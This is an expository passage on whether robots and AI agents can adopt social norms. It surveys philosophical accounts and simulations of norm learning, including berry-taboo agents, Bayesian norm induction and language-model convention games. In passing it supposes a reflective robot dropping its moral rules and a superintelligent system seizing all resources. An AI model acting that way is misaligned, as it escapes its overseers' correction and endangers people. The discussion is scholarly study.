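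Philosophers have also proposed mindshaping as a model for social robotics, the field that builds robots to interact with people. They start from the claim that humans are biologically predisposed to learn and teach norms, which makes it easier for them to understand one another. Roboticists could try to give machines similar abilities. The mechanism might be in the one being shaped, as with imitation, or in the one doing the shaping, as with teaching, so a robot could take either role. *The Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping* (Zawidzki and Tison, 2025) has 37 chapters, two of them on AI. In one of these, *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch (2025) considers whether shaping a robot could make it a person.

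Several further conclusions are plausible inferences from this work, not findings. A robot could certainly run the calculation that Anna and Ben went through, and its preferences would then depend on those of the people around it. But it would need to learn what they prefer, and it would again have difficulty with mindreading because it has not had a human upbringing. Shaping might still help by making the robot easier for people to predict. And if Huebner is right that much human shaping works through ordinary reward and punishment, machines that learn from rewards may already have part of what they need.

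Designers may have reason not to build such a robot. Ross and colleagues say that large-scale changes in norms have very often come from cultural imperialism and coercion, and that adapting one's preferences often means accommodating someone more powerful. A robot whose preferences others can change is open to the same pressure, and an owner could use a robot that shapes its users to put that pressure on them. Kuran's cases also suggest that a robot that had come to prefer an unpopular norm might go on following it after everyone else had stopped, whereas one that only tracked the norm could drop it as soon as people did.

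## What a machine would need in order to adopt a norm

A café robot could come to prefer waiting in the queue to pushing in, yet have no view about whether anyone ought to wait. Philosophers disagree about what else it would need to hold the norm as its own standard. Some say that it must be able to examine the norm and find it worth following, or that what happens must matter to it. Others reply that many people who queue would fail these tests.

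### Endorsing a rule

In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues wrote that the ultimate aim in building artificial moral agents should be an agent that deserves moral praise. In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?* (2017), the philosopher Frodo Podschwadek asked what would follow if engineers took this literally. He argues that we praise people for doing right only if we think they could have done otherwise and acted because they valued the rule. This excludes people who behave well from fear of punishment and machines whose design leaves them no choice.

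His example is MU14, an imaginary maintenance robot at a military base. When a crate blocks a doorway, MU14 checks that moving it is permissible and moves it. Then Frank, a colleague who is slightly drunk and in a bad mood, stands in a doorway and refuses to let the robot through. MU14 has a built-in taser. To hold back in a way that deserves praise, it needs three beliefs:

- A: Tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
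- B: Tasering Frank in these circumstances is morally impermissible.
- C: It is morally good to accept B as a valid judgment on A.

Podschwadek calls this acceptance normative endorsement. If MU14 held back only because it expected a penalty, that expectation would replace B and the robot would not need C, so it would be a tracker.

Podschwadek leaves open whether a robot must be conscious to meet these requirements, since he counts as a belief any state that plays the role beliefs play in people. He also answers the objection that people hardly ever reason in three layers. He agrees that most of us usually act from habit, but argues that we could question the rules we learned and change our conduct if they seemed unjustified. A machine might develop as children do, first obeying because others demand it and later, ideally, coming to value the rules themselves.

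An agent that can endorse a rule can also reject it. A machine that reasons well might quickly notice that moral rules conflict and leave many situations uncovered. It could try to improve the rules or improvise where none applies, but it could also give them less weight or drop them. A manufacturer might prevent this by making the robot unable to reconsider the rules, if that is technically possible. In Podschwadek's view, such a robot would be good only as a tool is good, like a knife that is sharp.

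The philosopher Susan Wolf would dispute the link between praise and the power to do wrong. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) reports her argument that a person who is incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting well. If she is right, MU14 might not need the power to reject its rules. Podschwadek could answer that the kind person would notice if a rule started to require cruelty, whereas the fail-safe robot would keep obeying it. This answer seems right, but it would require the robot to be responsive to reasons, which is not quite the same as being free to do wrong.

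Podschwadek's account also needs adjusting to fit social norms. Few people in a queue think it morally good to accept that the line forms on the left of the till, and Hart allowed that people may accept a rule merely out of tradition. A weaker version of C would be enough, such as the belief that local custom is reason enough. All three of MU14's beliefs concern its own options, but an agent that had adopted the norm would also have a view on whether Frank is wrong to block the door.

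Finally, a programmer could write C into a robot's memory as easily as B. Whether the robot has adopted a norm must therefore depend on how it came to hold the belief, or on what could make it give the belief up. Podschwadek seems to see this, since he insists that MU14's desire to follow moral rules must not be permanent.

### Whether anything matters to a machine

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that machines lack something more basic than the power to reflect, which is caring about what happens. His best-known remark on the subject, "Computers don't give a damn", is quoted in an Epoché Magazine essay (2023) about trusting software with life-and-death decisions. In a documentary about Martin Heidegger, a philosopher who influenced him, Haugeland says that one of the most fundamental differences between people and machines is that it matters to us what happens in the world (discussed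 in the blog post *Do ogregores give a damn?*, 2023).

Applied to norms, the argument is that a machine can't hold a norm as its own standard, because that requires caring whether people keep it, and a machine can't care if nothing matters to it. MU14 could therefore have all three of its beliefs and still not mind what happened to Frank. When someone pushes in at the counter, the customers behind lose time and feel slighted, but on this view a robot that reports the breach loses nothing, even if it had to wait longer.

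Browning and LeCun make the same claim about language models in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*. They discuss chatbots that called a reporter ugly and told strangers they loved them. Whether a chatbot has such lapses is poor evidence of whether it cares about norms, because people who care about manners also say dreadful things, and a chatbot that never embarrassed anyone might still not care.

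The second premise needs closer examination. If it means that machines have no feelings, it may well be true of present machines, but then the first premise needs more defence, since Hart denied that accepting a rule requires a feeling of compulsion. If it means that machines have nothing to gain or lose, it is open to doubt.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2025) accept that chatbots lack consciousness, emotion and a unified self, but doubt that an agent needs these to adopt a norm. Companies have no unified mind either, yet they follow or violate norms, and courts can fine them or break them up. Chai and Railton think it is enough that an agent can pursue goals, cooperate, keep or violate norms, and respond to incentives. Applying the central idea of social contract theory to machines, they add that artificial agents would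 have their own reasons to want norms. Any agent with goals needs some freedom, security and resources to pursue them. A superintelligent system that seized all the resources would threaten other artificial agents as much as it threatened people, so they too would gain from mutual restraint.

The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks, because a fine works by worrying some of the people who make up a company, and an artificial agent isn't made up of people. The social contract argument doesn't depend on this comparison, but it gives the agent a prudential reason to keep a norm, and an agent that keeps a norm only because it benefits from restraint may break it when the benefit ends. Hart did allow that someone can accept a rule out of long-term self-interest. An agent could adopt a norm for that reason if it then stopped recalculating whether to comply at every opportunity to break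 it.

Haugeland's defenders can still say that a machine can have a goal without caring about it. A thermostat has a target temperature but doesn't care whether the room is cold. A more capable machine might give up other things for a goal, defend it against interference and return to it after setbacks. If caring consists in doing such things, machines could come to care by degrees, but if it requires something more, no amount of such behaviour would prove that a machine cares. *Do ogregores give a damn?* finds it plausible that AI systems don't care, "at least not yet", and asks whether only humans can.

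### Robots as companions

In *A willingness to be vulnerable* (2021), Stephen Setman argues that we should welcome robots into personal relationships only if they have a social capacity that works much like our own capacity for norms. He argues from three premises: ordinary relationships make people psychologically vulnerable, people in them attach great importance to one another's attitudes, and people tend to attribute minds to machines, often far beyond what the machines can do. Someone who lives with a robot is therefore likely to be vulnerable to attitudes that the robot may not have.

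Suppose a widower tells his companion robot that its joke about his wife's funeral hurt him. If its designer had foreseen the problem, the robot might then follow a rule against jokes about death, but perhaps joke about her cooking the next day. A friend would understand that the complaint applied to more than funerals, and would expect him to tell her if she misjudged him again. Setman says human norm psychology involves this kind of open-ended responsiveness to correction, including praise and blame. Programming a robot in advance to conform to rules doesn't supply this responsiveness, because the corrections that matter are often ones nobody foresaw.

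Setman asks only for a capacity that functions like ours, so he need not show that anything matters to the robot. But his third premise also counts against building that capacity, because a robot that took criticism gracefully would encourage people to attribute even more of a mind to it. One could conclude that designers should make companion robots less like people, so that their owners expect less of them. Setman could agree, since he treats the capacity as necessary but doesn't claim that it is enough. A companion robot could also have Tay's problem of bad teachers, since it may have only one owner to learn from, and that owner may be cruel.

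*Robot Rulez!?* describes how robots could change social practices. Some practices are loose, meaning that people keep reshaping them as they go along, and others are rigid. If robots could manage only rigid practices, they might make loose ones more rigid. Robots that could take part in loose practices would help to shape them, and people might then have to recognise the robots as co-authors of those practices, or even as persons. If the widower's robot can learn what counts as a hurtful joke in his house, it may also influence what counts as one.

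### What responsibility practices ask for

Gogoshin looks at what people actually require of one another. She follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who in 1962 explained responsibility through reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A responsible agent is one whom people can fittingly hold responsible.
2. In holding others responsible, people mostly respond to behaviour, because they can't observe anyone's reasons.
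3. Their responses also shape behaviour directly, by making it painful or pleasant, and affect people's reasons only indirectly.
4. So the practice asks only for a capacity to behave reliably in line with norms.
5. A robot with this capacity would be responsible, and would belong to the moral community.

Gogoshin supports the second step by pointing out that we rarely ask people why they did the right thing. We praise those who help, though some may only want to impress bystanders. We do ask people to explain wrongdoing, but they often make up their reasons afterwards.

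To support the third, she imagines a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment gives him a reason to apologise and to avoid being resented in future. But neither is the reason he should have kept his promise. That reason would have been just as strong if his friend had felt no resentment. Gogoshin concludes that when we blame and praise people, we are in a sense programming one another.

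The second step seems the weakest. People can use behaviour as evidence of something else they care about, as a doctor uses symptoms to identify the disease she wants to cure. If the friend learned that the man had spent the evening in hospital, the resentment would vanish, although he failed to turn up in both cases. Gogoshin accepts that we value acting for the right reasons and says that our practices can't apply the distinction well enough, but a practice can have a purpose that it often fails to achieve.

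Gogoshin also considers what blaming a robot would achieve. The philosopher Dina Babushkina objects that robots can't suffer from condemnation, feel guilty or receive forgiveness. With nobody to take up the blame, there would be a "blame vacuum" that people might fill with scapegoats. Gogoshin replies that an agent can be responsible even when there is no point in blaming it. She adds that many people can't respond to blame as we would like because of addiction, mental disorder or a terrible childhood. They and their victims need institutions that can make amends on the wrongdoer's behalf, and such institutions could cover robots too. But she concedes that the vacuum could cause serious trouble unless society first agreed on what robots should do.

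Gogoshin's argument implies that a sufficiently reliable tracker would be responsible even if it had not adopted any norm. She reserves the term "moral autonomy" for acting on moral reasons themselves, and considers it neither a realistic nor a desirable goal for robots. But reliability is a demanding standard, and a tracker that queues only to avoid complaints would not meet it. Gogoshin says that people conditioned by others keep behaving well after the rewards and punishments stop. A robot would have to do the same to count as reliable, and doing so is part of adopting a norm.

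### Normative regularities and "ought-thought"

Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews question whether even human norms have a single psychology behind them. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, they observe that most theorists try to explain one capacity that nearly all humans share, the capacity to learn, follow and enforce the norms of their community. Westra and Andrews call it "ought-thought". These theorists use it both to explain why every human group has norms and to decide what counts as a norm. If something else produces a pattern of conformity and sanction, they say the pattern isn't a true norm.

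Theorists disagree about what ought-thought is. Some identify it with representing a rule. Others require a motive to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, or Bicchieri's beliefs and preferences, or a distinctive feeling, or a sense of shared goals. Westra and Andrews argue that this disagreement has brought research on animals to an impasse. Capuchin monkeys object to unequal pay, chimpanzees step in to prevent infanticide, and dogs and wolves have rules about how roughly they may play. Critics reply that simpler processes could explain the chimpanzees' behaviour without any representation of rules. No experiment could satisfy all the theorists. Even if researchers ruled out the simpler processes, those who think norms depend on feelings would say that the animals never needed to represent rules, and those who require shared goals would say that representing rules isn't enough.

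The dispute about machines has much the same form. Podschwadek's test requires a robot to be able to examine its own beliefs, so a robot that cared about queueing but lacked this ability would fail. Passing the test would not be enough for Haugeland, who requires the robot to care.

Westra and Andrews propose starting with patterns of behavior and looking for the mechanisms afterwards. They call these patterns normative regularities and deliberately leave psychology out of the definition. A pattern qualifies if members of a community mostly conform to it and sanctions give them an incentive to do so. If a norm is so strong that nobody breaks it, the test is whether breaking it would bring sanctions.

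They then argue that many different mechanisms sustain such patterns in people:

| | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Learning a norm | Instruction; working out what others expect; copying the majority or prestigious people; reward and punishment; inherited dispositions |
| Conforming to it | Avoiding punishment; material and social rewards; surroundings that make conforming easy |
| Maintaining it in others | Punishment by bystanders; gossip; revenge; reconciliation; praise; favouring one's own group; liking predictable people |

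Some ways of conforming to a norm require very little thought. Someone who stands still on an escalator while others walk may get jostled until she starts walking too, without thinking of a rule. At a ski resort, most people stay on the marked runs because those lead to the chairlift and the car park. The ski patrol scolds anyone who goes out of bounds, but a skier can conform for years without knowing that the rule exists. A single act of enforcement can also have several motives. A woman who confronts a queue-jumper may want revenge, wish to teach him a lesson and hope that onlookers will admire her. Westra and Andrews suggest that norms with several sources of support may last longer, since they can survive the loss of one.

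An obvious objection is that this includes far too much. When Mormon crickets run short of protein and salt, they start to eat each other. Each cricket chases the one in front and flees the one behind, forming bands that can be ten kilometres long. This is a pattern of conformity, and cannibalism maintains it. Westra and Andrews accept that it is a normative regularity. They say researchers who want a narrower class can define one without referring to anyone's mental states, by picking out regularities that persist after the sanctions stop, or those in which members also hold one another responsible for sanctioning.

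### Internalising and avowing

Westra and Andrews also mention Daniel Kelly's 2022 distinction between two ways of adopting a norm. A person internalises a norm when automatic processes lead her to take it up and give her a motive to follow and enforce it for its own sake. She avows a norm when she deliberately takes it up, with some effort, to regulate herself. The newcomer to Britain who finds himself glaring at a queue-jumper has internalised queueing. A manager who resolves to stop interrupting her colleagues, and has to remind herself at every meeting, has avowed a norm.

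Podschwadek's account fits avowal much better. People never chose many of the norms they hold most firmly, and he can count these as adopted only because people could review them later.

For machines, the distinction between avowing a norm and internalising it does not match the one between top-down and bottom-up design. To avow an explicit rule, a robot would have to take it up for its own purposes. Merely consulting a rule that the programmer chose resembles avowal but falls short of it. Training by reward might produce something closer to internalisation if the robot kept conforming and objecting to breaches even when no reward depended on it.

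### Norm-like patterns

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill likes that Westra and Andrews leave the mechanisms open. But in the lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns*, he objects that a normative regularity gives nobody a reason to conform apart from the rewards and penalties. He makes the same objection to Cecilia Heyes's "implicit normative behaviours", in which animals or people comply and enforce compliance without commenting on it, perhaps through reinforcement learning alone.

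In his alternative, a norm-like pattern of behaviour must exist because of acts that help to uphold it by rewarding, punishing or signalling compliance. Upholding the pattern must be the collective goal of some or all of these acts. A collective goal is an outcome to which several agents' actions are directed together, not an intention in anyone's mind. For Butterfill, actions have a collective goal if the agents coordinate them and coordination of this kind normally makes the outcome more likely. This probably excludes the crickets, since they don't seem to coordinate their attacks to keep the band marching.

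Butterfill admits that this definition contains nothing normative yet. If natural selection or reinforcement learning produces the pattern, there is still no reason why anyone should conform. Attitudes about what people ought to do would supply a reason, but the account would then no longer be minimal. He conjectures that feelings such as disgust and social pain could solve this problem, because they exist partly to help us create shared patterns. If so, a person can reasonably think they should conform without knowing why. He acknowledges that the measured effects of such feelings on moral judgment are small and vary from person to person.

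Robots could easily meet the definition. Two robots could, for example, coordinate their objections to queue-jumpers to maintain the queue. But if their objections came from training alone, the first side of the dilemma would apply to them, and Butterfill's suggested solution requires feelings. The minimal account, which was meant to avoid demanding psychological requirements, would then raise Haugeland's question again.

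### From individuals to groups

Westra and Andrews wrote about people and animals, but their definition can also be applied to a café where half the customers are robots. Suppose each robot queues and beeps at anyone who pushes in, and people hate the noise. Queueing is then a normative regularity, and the robots help to maintain it. Westra and Andrews adopt Dennett's idea of a real pattern, and they see no deeper question about whether the norm exists, because "the pattern is the social norm". So their view does make it easier to count as taking part in a norm.

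It does not weaken the requirements for adopting a norm, because a fact about the café doesn't settle what is true of each robot in it. The skier who has never heard of the rule takes part in the norm against going out of bounds, but nobody would call it her own standard. The same is true of the planner that joined the queue because tables blocked the other routes.

Their two further distinctions come closer to adoption and could be applied to individuals. An engineer could stop all the complaints and see whether a robot still queues, then see whether it objects to robots that fail to beep. But a robot with only a fixed instruction to queue would pass the first test indefinitely, and a second instruction would let it pass the other. One response is to require something psychological after all. Another is to add more tests, such as whether the robot abandons the norm when it no longer serves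 its purpose and extends it sensibly to new cases, and to hold that an agent that passes enough of them has adopted the norm. The rule-following objection would remain, since the results of any finite set of tests are consistent with more than one rule.

Pluralism is a stronger reply to people who would rule machines out in advance. If someone says that a robot can't adopt norms because it learns from rewards or doesn't work out what others believe, Westra and Andrews can point to people who acquire norms in the same way. The objector would then have to explain why learning this way disqualifies machines but not people.

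### Agency without a single threshold

Another objection is that a machine can't adopt norms at all because it isn't an agent. The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued that agents need intentional mental states, and that these presuppose consciousness. But John Symons and Syed AbuMusab argue in *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024) that agency comes in different kinds and degrees, and that looking for a single threshold gets in the way of answering urgent ethical questions.

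When a Tesla crashes on autopilot, investigators have to separate the car's decisions from the driver's to divide the blame between the driver and the developers, even if nobody blames the car. The car's agency also varies with the setting. A car that copes well on a motorway may fail on a narrow street when an ambulance needs to pass. Pedestrians might expect it to drive partly onto the pavement in Lisbon but be alarmed if it did so in San Francisco. Simply classifying the car as an agent or not would leave out both its share of the decisions and these differences between settings.

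For a lower limit, Symons and Abumusab borrow three conditions from Xabier Barandiaran and two colleagues, and apply them to chatbots:

1. Individuality: the agent is distinct from its surroundings. A chatbot is one identifiable party to a conversation.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the agent can itself alter how it interacts with its surroundings. A cloud drifts wherever the air takes it, but a gliding bird adjusts its flight. A chatbot shapes the conversation according to its own internal constraints.
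3. Normativity: the agent regulates what it does by norms or rules. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, for instance, had 23 rules for conversation.

They conclude that chatbots have at least minimal social agency. They don't infer that chatbots deserve praise or blame, and they leave open whether moral agency has a threshold. They also don't trust users' impressions, since companies design chatbots that say "I" and mention experiences the chatbots never had.

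Barandiaran and colleagues meant the third condition to cover even very simple cell-like systems, which have no social norms, so "norm" here must mean something like a standard by which an activity can succeed or fail. A chatbot that keeps to its developers' 23 rules and a bird that stays in the air both meet the condition. The first condition raises a difficulty for language models. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and a correction in one of them may leave no trace in the others. If the agent is instead something that exists only within a single conversation, it may not last long enough for anyone to hold it to a norm.

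Their method can still help us think about adoption, which also seems to have parts. The tracker that tries to avoid complaints learns from correction, and BOID's social robot keeps to its rules when nobody is watching. MU14 can question its rules, though Podschwadek doesn't describe it judging anyone else's conduct.

Children are evidence against the threshold view, on which these are only fragments and adoption begins when they come together in an agent that cares. Westra and Andrews cite studies in which young children treat whatever adults do as the right way to do it and correct others who do it differently. They do this at an age when they are probably not working out what anyone believes about the norm, and long before they could form anything like belief C. People therefore enforce norms well before they reflect on them, and it would be odd to say that the children have no part of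 what adults have.

### Whether to build such a robot

Dorsch thinks that robots might eventually acquire the more advanced parts too. If people shaped a social robot as they shape one another, it could learn to represent mental states, including its own, and to adjust its behaviour to changing norms. It might also come to know which norms it held. Dorsch says that such a robot could regulate itself by norms to a degree we usually reserve for humans, and could meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood.

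Dorsch advises against trying to cultivate moral responsibility in machines. An agent that knew itself in this way would have a claim on our care, and we would have to provide for its welfare. But our capacity to care for others is limited, and people, animals and the environment already need more of it than they get. He concludes that such attempts could destabilise the moral practices on which that care depends.

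Gogoshin holds that a robot could be responsible without having the rights that sentience would bring. She cites the philosopher Christian List, who also thinks an artificial system could be responsible without being conscious, and so without the full protections we give one another. On their view, engineers might build a robot that regulates itself by norms but has no welfare to look after. Dorsch's worry would remain, however, because people may care for such a robot anyway if Setman is right that they attribute minds to machines far too readily.

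Caution also carries a risk because, as Chai and Railton point out, a machine that does whatever its user wants is only as safe as the user. They think artificial agents will need some of the independence of children, who start to resist requests from adults that they see as harmful or unfair as early as age three or four. A café robot that refused an order to shove a customer aside would show a little of this independence, and it might not need self-knowledge to refuse. Whether engineers can build the more general ability to refuse harmful orders without the self-knowledge that worries Dorsch depends on how far the parts of adoption can exist separately in machines, as they do in young children.

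## Agents that pick up norms from one another

If all the customers at the coffee counter were robots that nobody had programmed to queue, they might still form a line, and might even start to object when one of them pushed in. Researchers have built simulated societies like this since at least the 1990s to see what artificial agents learn from one another without people present.

In much of this research, a norm has "emerged" once a large enough share of the agents behave alike. By that measure, robots that all paid by card would have a norm of paying by card. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) follows this practice and uses "norm" and "convention" interchangeably, while noting that norms generally involve a threat of sanction. A group of planners, trackers or adopters can converge, meaning that its members come to behave alike, so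 we can't tell from convergence which kind of agent we are looking at.

### The poisonous berry

Human societies have many rules with no obvious use, such as rules about hairstyles, hand gestures and which harmless foods one may not eat. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these "silly rules" in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022) and ask why there are so many. One existing explanation is that they are an easy way to show group membership. Another is that people can't tell which of their inherited rules matter. For example, many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term harm to health, but often nobody there knows the reason. Köster and colleagues accepted that both explanations may be partly right, but suspected that silly rules also serve a more basic purpose by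 giving a group practice in enforcing rules.

The test used eight agents on a two-dimensional grid scattered with berries of different colours. A berry is worth four points, and there are plenty for everyone. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred time steps after an agent eats one, every further berry is worth only one point to it. By then it may have eaten several other kinds, so it has great difficulty working out which kind caused the drop. Engineers call this a credit assignment problem.

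Each agent can also fire a "punishing beam" at another. In some versions of the game certain berries are taboo, and an agent that eats one becomes marked, which means that it changes colour in the eyes of the others but not in its own. The payoffs for firing the beam depend on the mark:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |

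Punishment always lowers the group's total reward, but an agent gains reward by punishing a marked agent. The threat of punishment also discourages eating taboo berries. Even an agent with no other berry in reach does better to leave a harmless taboo berry alone once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. Köster and colleagues compare the arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a public official could declare an act unlawful but ordinary citizens had to enforce the ruling.

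The agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error. They see raw pixels and can turn, step and fire. They start with no concept of a norm or a punishment. The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules: no taboos, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

The 2021 manuscript of the study, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, traces the order in which the agents learned. First they stopped firing at unmarked agents. Then they became better at catching marked ones, so successful punishments rose. They began to avoid taboo berries only after that, and punishments fell again because there were fewer offenders. Agents in the populations without taboos never learned to avoid the poison.

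At first, agents with the pointless taboo broke the rules more often and punished one another more, because they had two forbidden berries instead of one. Later, they ate fewer taboo berries than agents with a single taboo and spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues' explanation is that the pointless taboo gave agents more practice at enforcing rules. Chasing an offender and aiming the beam takes the same skill whatever the offender ate, while complying requires learning to recognise a particular berry. With practice, punishment became quicker and more certain, which made it easier for agents to connect it with the berry that had caused it.

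The data fit this explanation fairly well. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos the correlation was −0.5, just short of statistical significance. The silly rule's benefit to the group's total score was temporary, however. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule raised the total in only the third and fourth of ten training periods. Keeping up a pointless rule still lowers the score somewhat after everyone has learned to enforce the useful one.

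The agents seem to meet Westra and Andrews's definition of a normative regularity, since they mostly conform and sanctions give them a reason to. It is harder to say whether any agent has adopted the taboo. The researchers took agents out of training, switched off their learning, and put each one alone in an empty room with a single berry. The agents avoided the berries that had been taboo, including the harmless one, even with nobody there to punish them. They behaved like the adopter who stays in line when the barista has turned away. But a habit would have the same effect, and an agent that kept learning in the empty room would presumably find that the harmless berry was worth four points.

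Their enforcement is open to a similar doubt. An agent that earns 15 points for each offender it catches resembles a bounty hunter more than a customer who objects to queue-jumping. Köster and colleagues say that the points can represent inner satisfaction as well as an outside reward, and an agent that enjoyed punishing offenders would be more like the adopter. Either way, the researchers supplied the motive, and the agents learned only how to act on it. The researchers also supplied the taboos, which they acknowledge is a clear limitation. The experiment therefore shows a slow kind of norm sensitivity, in which agents learn from sanctions what to avoid.

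A defender could reply that human enforcement is often no more sophisticated. Cecilia Heyes's *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024) argues that much of it rests on simple processes. People and other animals like what is familiar, and unexpected events tend to cause unpleasant arousal. People therefore feel good and act friendly when they see normal behaviour, and feel bad and act less friendly when they see a breach. If Heyes is right, the simplicity of the berry agents doesn't disqualify them. But her account suggests that people's discomfort depends on what they have grown used to in their own group and would change if the group's customs changed, whereas the berry agents punish whichever agents the game marks.

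### Working out the rules from behaviour

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) removed sanctions. Their agents infer a group's norms by watching what its members give up. A customer in a hurry who still goes to the end of the line probably has a reason, which could be a norm. Malle and colleagues had suggested using the same clue to identify people's norms.

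A Markov game is one in which several agents act at each step, and what happens next depends only on the current state and their actions. In this game, agents collect apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Growth slows as a river gets dirty, so an agent has to clean it. Each agent has its own plot of land, and some have the role of cleaner or farmer.

The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's plot. Others are obligations, which have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, if the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The learner assigns each candidate a probability of being in force.

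To update these probabilities, the learner calculates how likely the other agents' actions would be if a given norm were in force. It assumes that these agents plan sensibly, know the norms and dislike breaking them. It also assumes that the probability of an agent choosing an action is proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the action's value to that agent, so better actions are more likely but agents can still make mistakes.

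Suppose an agent passes an apple on someone else's plot. It can take the apple, which is worth 1, or walk on, which is worth 0. If there is a norm against taking it, breaking the norm costs 3, so taking the apple is worth −2. (These numbers are illustrative.) The chances that the agent walks on are then

without the norm: 1 / (1 + exp(1)) ≈ 0.27

with the norm: 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88.

The learner sees the agent walk on. If it began with a probability of 0.05 that the norm was in force, Bayes' rule gives

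0.05 × 0.88 / (0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.27) ≈ 0.15.

One such observation triples its confidence but leaves it far from sure. Each further apple left alone multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 3.3:

| Apples left alone | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the norm | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Finally, the learner plans its actions. In principle, it would subtract from the value of each action a penalty for every norm the action would break, multiplied by the probability that the norm is in force. After two observations, taking the apple would be worth 1 − 3 × 0.36, slightly below zero, so the learner would leave it. But 68 candidate norms can combine into 2⁶⁸ different sets, far too many to check. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan therefore treat each norm separately and use one of two shortcuts. The learner either obeys every norm whose probability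 passes a threshold, or randomly draws a set of norms according to their probabilities and obeys that set for a while. It normally collects apples while respecting the prohibitions, and switches to fulfilling an obligation when one is triggered.

In the main test, one learner joined three experienced agents that followed five norms, and it learned most of them within 300 steps. Earlier systems that learned norms from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions of steps, and the early training of the berry agents alone lasted 200 million. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian learner, which starts with a working model of its world, a list of possible norms that includes the correct ones, and a preference for complying. It also does more computing at each step. Still, its speed is much closer to that of a child or a foreign visitor, who can often learn a rule after seeing it applied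 a few times.

After 300 steps, the learner had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaner kept to its duties, so the river never got that dirty and the learner had never seen anyone move in those conditions. It also underestimated a real norm, giving a probability of only 0.4 to the farmers' duty to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the learner rarely saw the duty fulfilled. An observer who judged the Ik's norm of reciprocity by counting acts of reciprocity would make the same mistake.

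Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms could persist after the agents that followed them had died. They gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew none of the norms. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived three generations even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out, and did not reliably persist even when agents lived for 600 steps.

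The researchers were surprised that the agents forgot obligations, since a single learner had picked up most of them within 300 steps. Part of the reason is that a newcomer can learn prohibitions from five agents, because everyone obeys the same ones, but can learn its obligations only from the one other agent that shares its role. The planning shortcut probably contributed too. The agents drew a new set of norms every ten steps, and an agent on its way to clean the river would give up if the new set left out that obligation, so the agents watching had one fewer example to learn from. The forgetting may therefore be due more to the shortcut than to the nature of obligations.

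Norms also appeared in groups that started with none. Three learners tried out possible norms, took one another's experiments as evidence, and eventually agreed on a set. Many of these norms were silly, which makes sense because the agents disliked breaking any norm they believed in, whether or not it did any good.

This is the clearest case of norm sensitivity among the simulations. The agents detect a pattern, distinguish it from what self-interest would produce, and adjust to it. They follow it even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. That is part of adopting a norm, but the researchers built in this willingness. The researchers point out that learning to want to comply matters less for machines, since designers can often build in that desire.

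These agents treat a breach only as evidence about whether a norm exists. Suppose the learner in the worked example is 95% sure of the norm and then sees an agent take an apple from someone else's plot. By the same arithmetic, its confidence drops to about 76%. An adopter would think the agent had stolen an apple, while this learner only becomes less sure that there is a rule against it. The model also defines belief in a norm as the belief that everyone follows it nearly all the time, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. The agents hold no beliefs about what others think they ought to do. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest adding sanctions, including a second-order norm that obliges agents to punish offenders. An agent with that norm would respond to a theft, but it would still need a way to tell a breach from evidence that the norm had lapsed.

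### Language models that agree on a letter

The agents in both of these experiments had no information about human culture. Language models, by contrast, are AI systems trained to continue text, including text about many kinds of norms and conventions. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025, *Science Advances*) reports what happened when groups of these models played a coordination game.

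The standard version used 24 copies of one model. At each step, the program picked two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed the results of its last five games and instructed it to maximise its own score. The prompt did not mention a group or a goal of reaching agreement.

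The groups still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models tested, a single letter had taken over by the fifteenth population round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. The result was the same with groups of up to 200 agents and lists of up to 26 letters. In a version with two letters, an agent that had matched its partner in its first game kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time.

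Any of the letters would have worked equally well, but the groups favoured some over others. In some cases the individual models already had a preference. For example, nearly all started with A when they could choose from the whole alphabet. But groups also developed preferences that their members didn't seem to have. One model, choosing between Q and M, picked M 50.8% of the time in its first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By its third game it picked M 56.3% of the time, and that share rose further in later games.

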